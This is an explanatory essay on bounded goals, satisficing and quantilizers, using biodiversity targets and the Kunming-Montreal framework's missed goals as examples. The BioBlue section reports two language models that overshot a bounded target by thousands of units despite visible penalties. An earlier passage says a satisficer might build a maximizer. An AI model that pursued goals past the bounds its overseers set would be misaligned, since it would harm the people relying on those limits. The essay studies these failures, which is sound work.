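The expected total can be the wrong thing to bound, because an even chance of no ducks or 2,000 ducks has an expected total of 1,000. The user can rule out such gambles by also limiting another quantity, such as the number of years with fewer than 800 ducks. The guarantee also holds only inside the agent's model, and no model describes a real lake completely. The model must have a finite number of situations and never return to an earlier one.

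### Where the harm goes

Once an optimizer meets a target, it no longer has to improve that quantity, but it may still be trying to improve others. The hypothetical reserve manager in the discussion of Goodhart's law had a budget of 100 for birds, orchids, streams and footpaths, and bringing any one of them to level s cost s². Maximizing birds and orchids reduced the public's total benefit to 14.1. Suppose the manager instead has to bring birds and orchids to 5 each, which costs 50. If the other 50 goes to streams and footpaths, all four reach 5 and the total benefit is 20, the most the budget allows.

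But if the manager must also meet the targets at the lowest cost, streams and footpaths get nothing and the total is 10. That is worse than under the maximizer, though the manager returns half the budget. A bounded target for nature is therefore still dangerous when combined with an unbounded goal of saving money, and this is the usual combination in conservation planning.

More targets leave fewer things unprotected, provided someone measures them. Affinito, Butchart and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*, report how well the official indicators do this. A group of 45 experts divided the framework's goals and targets into 190 elements, each of which someone could measure separately, and judged whether the indicators covered them:

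| What governments report | Elements fully covered | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Required indicators only | 19% | 40% |
| Also the recommended breakdowns, such as by group of species | 22% | 41% |
| Also all optional indicators | 29% | 47% |

Even in the last case, 12% of the elements have no indicator. Coverage is best for the 2050 goal on ecosystems, species and genes, where the indicators at least partly cover 90% or more of the elements. They cover none of the elements of the goal on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. The figure in each row is a best case, because many countries lack the data to calculate the indicators.

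Some required indicators are questionnaires in which governments describe their own laws and procedures, and the answers can produce a score from 0 to 5. These indicators take little work to compile, but a government could raise its score by passing a law it never enforces.

### Stopping at good enough

A bounded goal does not specify how an optimizer searches for a plan. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for behavior organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough and changes its behavior once it finds one.

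*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule of this kind, in which an action's value is its share of past trials multiplied by its average result minus the aspiration level. Suppose an agency has used method A on 80% of its marshes and method B on the rest, and that A restored 50% of the marshes it was used on and B restored 40%. With an aspiration level of 45%, A's value is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B's is 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agency stays with A.

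If the aspiration level is 90%, A's value is −0.32 and B's is −0.10, so the agency switches to B, the worse method. As it uses B more, B's value falls below A's and the agency switches back. It never settles on either method because neither can reach 90%. An unattainable target therefore removes no pressure, and a powerful agent with such a target might keep looking for increasingly strange methods.

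*New paper* (2015), a post by the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes another problem: a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is often a very effective way to reach a threshold. The post introduces an alternative from Jessica Taylor, the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans human ecologists might draw up, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

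Random choice limits the damage from flaws that the score misses. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. If hidden costs are never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose one in 100,000 of the ecologists' plans has a hidden flaw that would cost $1 billion:

| How the plan is chosen | Expected hidden cost |
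|---|---|
| At random from the ecologists' plans | $10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | At most $100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | At most $1 million |
| Highest score, if the flawed plan has it | $1 billion |

*Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes Taylor's main theorem. If all you know about the hidden harm is that its expected value under the base distribution is within some limit, no other method gives a better guarantee for the same score. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, but raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

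The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If planners routinely drain marshes, a quantilizer based on their habits will often do so too. Risks also accumulate over repeated decisions. In the example, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% could have a one in 1,000 chance of picking a flawed plan each time. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions would be 63%. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Forethought says that how to train one is still an open problem.

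These limits matter less for a county that needs one restoration plan, and quantilizing over plans from experienced ecologists seems a sensible precaution there. Quantilizing would be a poor way to manage a whole country's land for decades.

### Staying within a range

Animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within ranges, a process called homeostasis. Any of these can be harmful when it is too high or too low. *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential* proposes building AI systems with goals of this form instead of quantities to maximize. Ranges suit much of ecology, since a lake can have too many or too few nutrients, and a wood can have too many or too few deer.

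Whether current AI systems would respect such ranges is a separate question. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple 100-step tasks, running each task ten times per model. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target by choosing how much to add. Both models mostly succeeded.

With two independent quantities, both models often started well and then pushed one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the second quantity until it was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. Near the end, it was adding 325 units in a step, which earned 325 points but incurred about 110,000 in penalties. The model was shown these penalties, and staying near the target would have scored far better, so it wasn't exploiting a loophole.

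In another task, the models had to balance two quantities with diminishing returns, but they tended to put everything into one. An explicit reminder to balance the two helped but didn't eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or defaulting to maximizing, but they didn't test these explanations.

Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the paper gives examples of failures but no overall failure rate. Newer models may well manage two quantities easily. But the experiment shows that a system can interpret a bounded goal correctly, pursue it correctly for a while and then stop keeping within the bound. The Kunming-Montreal framework has 23 targets, so a system managing them would face a much harder version of the problem.

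### Missed targets

Governments rarely reach their bounded biodiversity targets. The world missed all of the previous set, which expired in 2020, according to BusinessGreen's *'Earth's living systems are being compromised': World misses all UN biodiversity targets*. The global review of October 2026 found that the world was also off track for 2030, and that fewer than half of the national targets governments had assessed were on track. Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026) had reported similar findings in July from a draft of the review.

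These are the draft's figures for some of the main targets:

| Target | National targets on track or achieved | Progress according to indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2: restore 30% of degraded areas | 46% | 50% |
| 3: conserve 30% of land and sea | 50% | 25% |
| 4: halt extinctions | 36% | 0% |
| 6: halve invasive introductions | 32% | 67% |
| 18: cut harmful incentives by $500 billion a year | 26% | 33% |

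The two columns can differ widely because governments assess their progress toward national targets they chose themselves. A country that promises to protect 10% of its land and does so can report success. Eco-Business' *Revealed* describes an analysis of 137 countries' plans from early 2025, in which 70 countries didn't commit to protecting 30% of their territory. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* puts the combined national commitments at roughly 23% of the world's land and water by 2030, so the world would miss the 30% target even if every government kept its promise.

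The draft scorecard's color ratings were also generous. They were based on how the targets compared with one another instead of with full success, so a target could get green for national progress with only 43% of the related national targets on track.

Governments responded at COP17, the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan, with a plan called the Yerevan Pathway. Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026) reports that the plan sets no new targets and concentrates on meeting the existing ones. Donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding, but developed countries had already missed a commitment to provide at least $20 billion a year by 2025. Eco-Business' *COP17* found few concrete steps against the causes of biodiversity loss, and Varshney (2026) concluded in *CBD COP17* that countries are better at setting targets than at meeting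 them.

This record is weak evidence on whether bounds prevent excessive optimization, because a bound can do so only once someone reaches it. It does show that a numerical target alone doesn't create the will to act. Seven of the 23 targets include a figure to reach by 2030. On average, 36% of the national targets related to those seven were on track, compared with just over 40% for the other sixteen. The gap isn't good evidence against numerical targets, because it is small and failure is easier to see when there is a figure.

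Better enforcement would help with governments' unkept promises, but it wouldn't close the gap between 23% and 30%, which exists because each country sets its own level. It could also encourage governments to choose the 30% that is easiest to protect. A government that faces a penalty in 2030 and has protected only 18% of its land has a strong reason to declare reserves wherever nobody will object. Checking only the area would reward that choice, so inspectors would also have to check what lives in the reserves.
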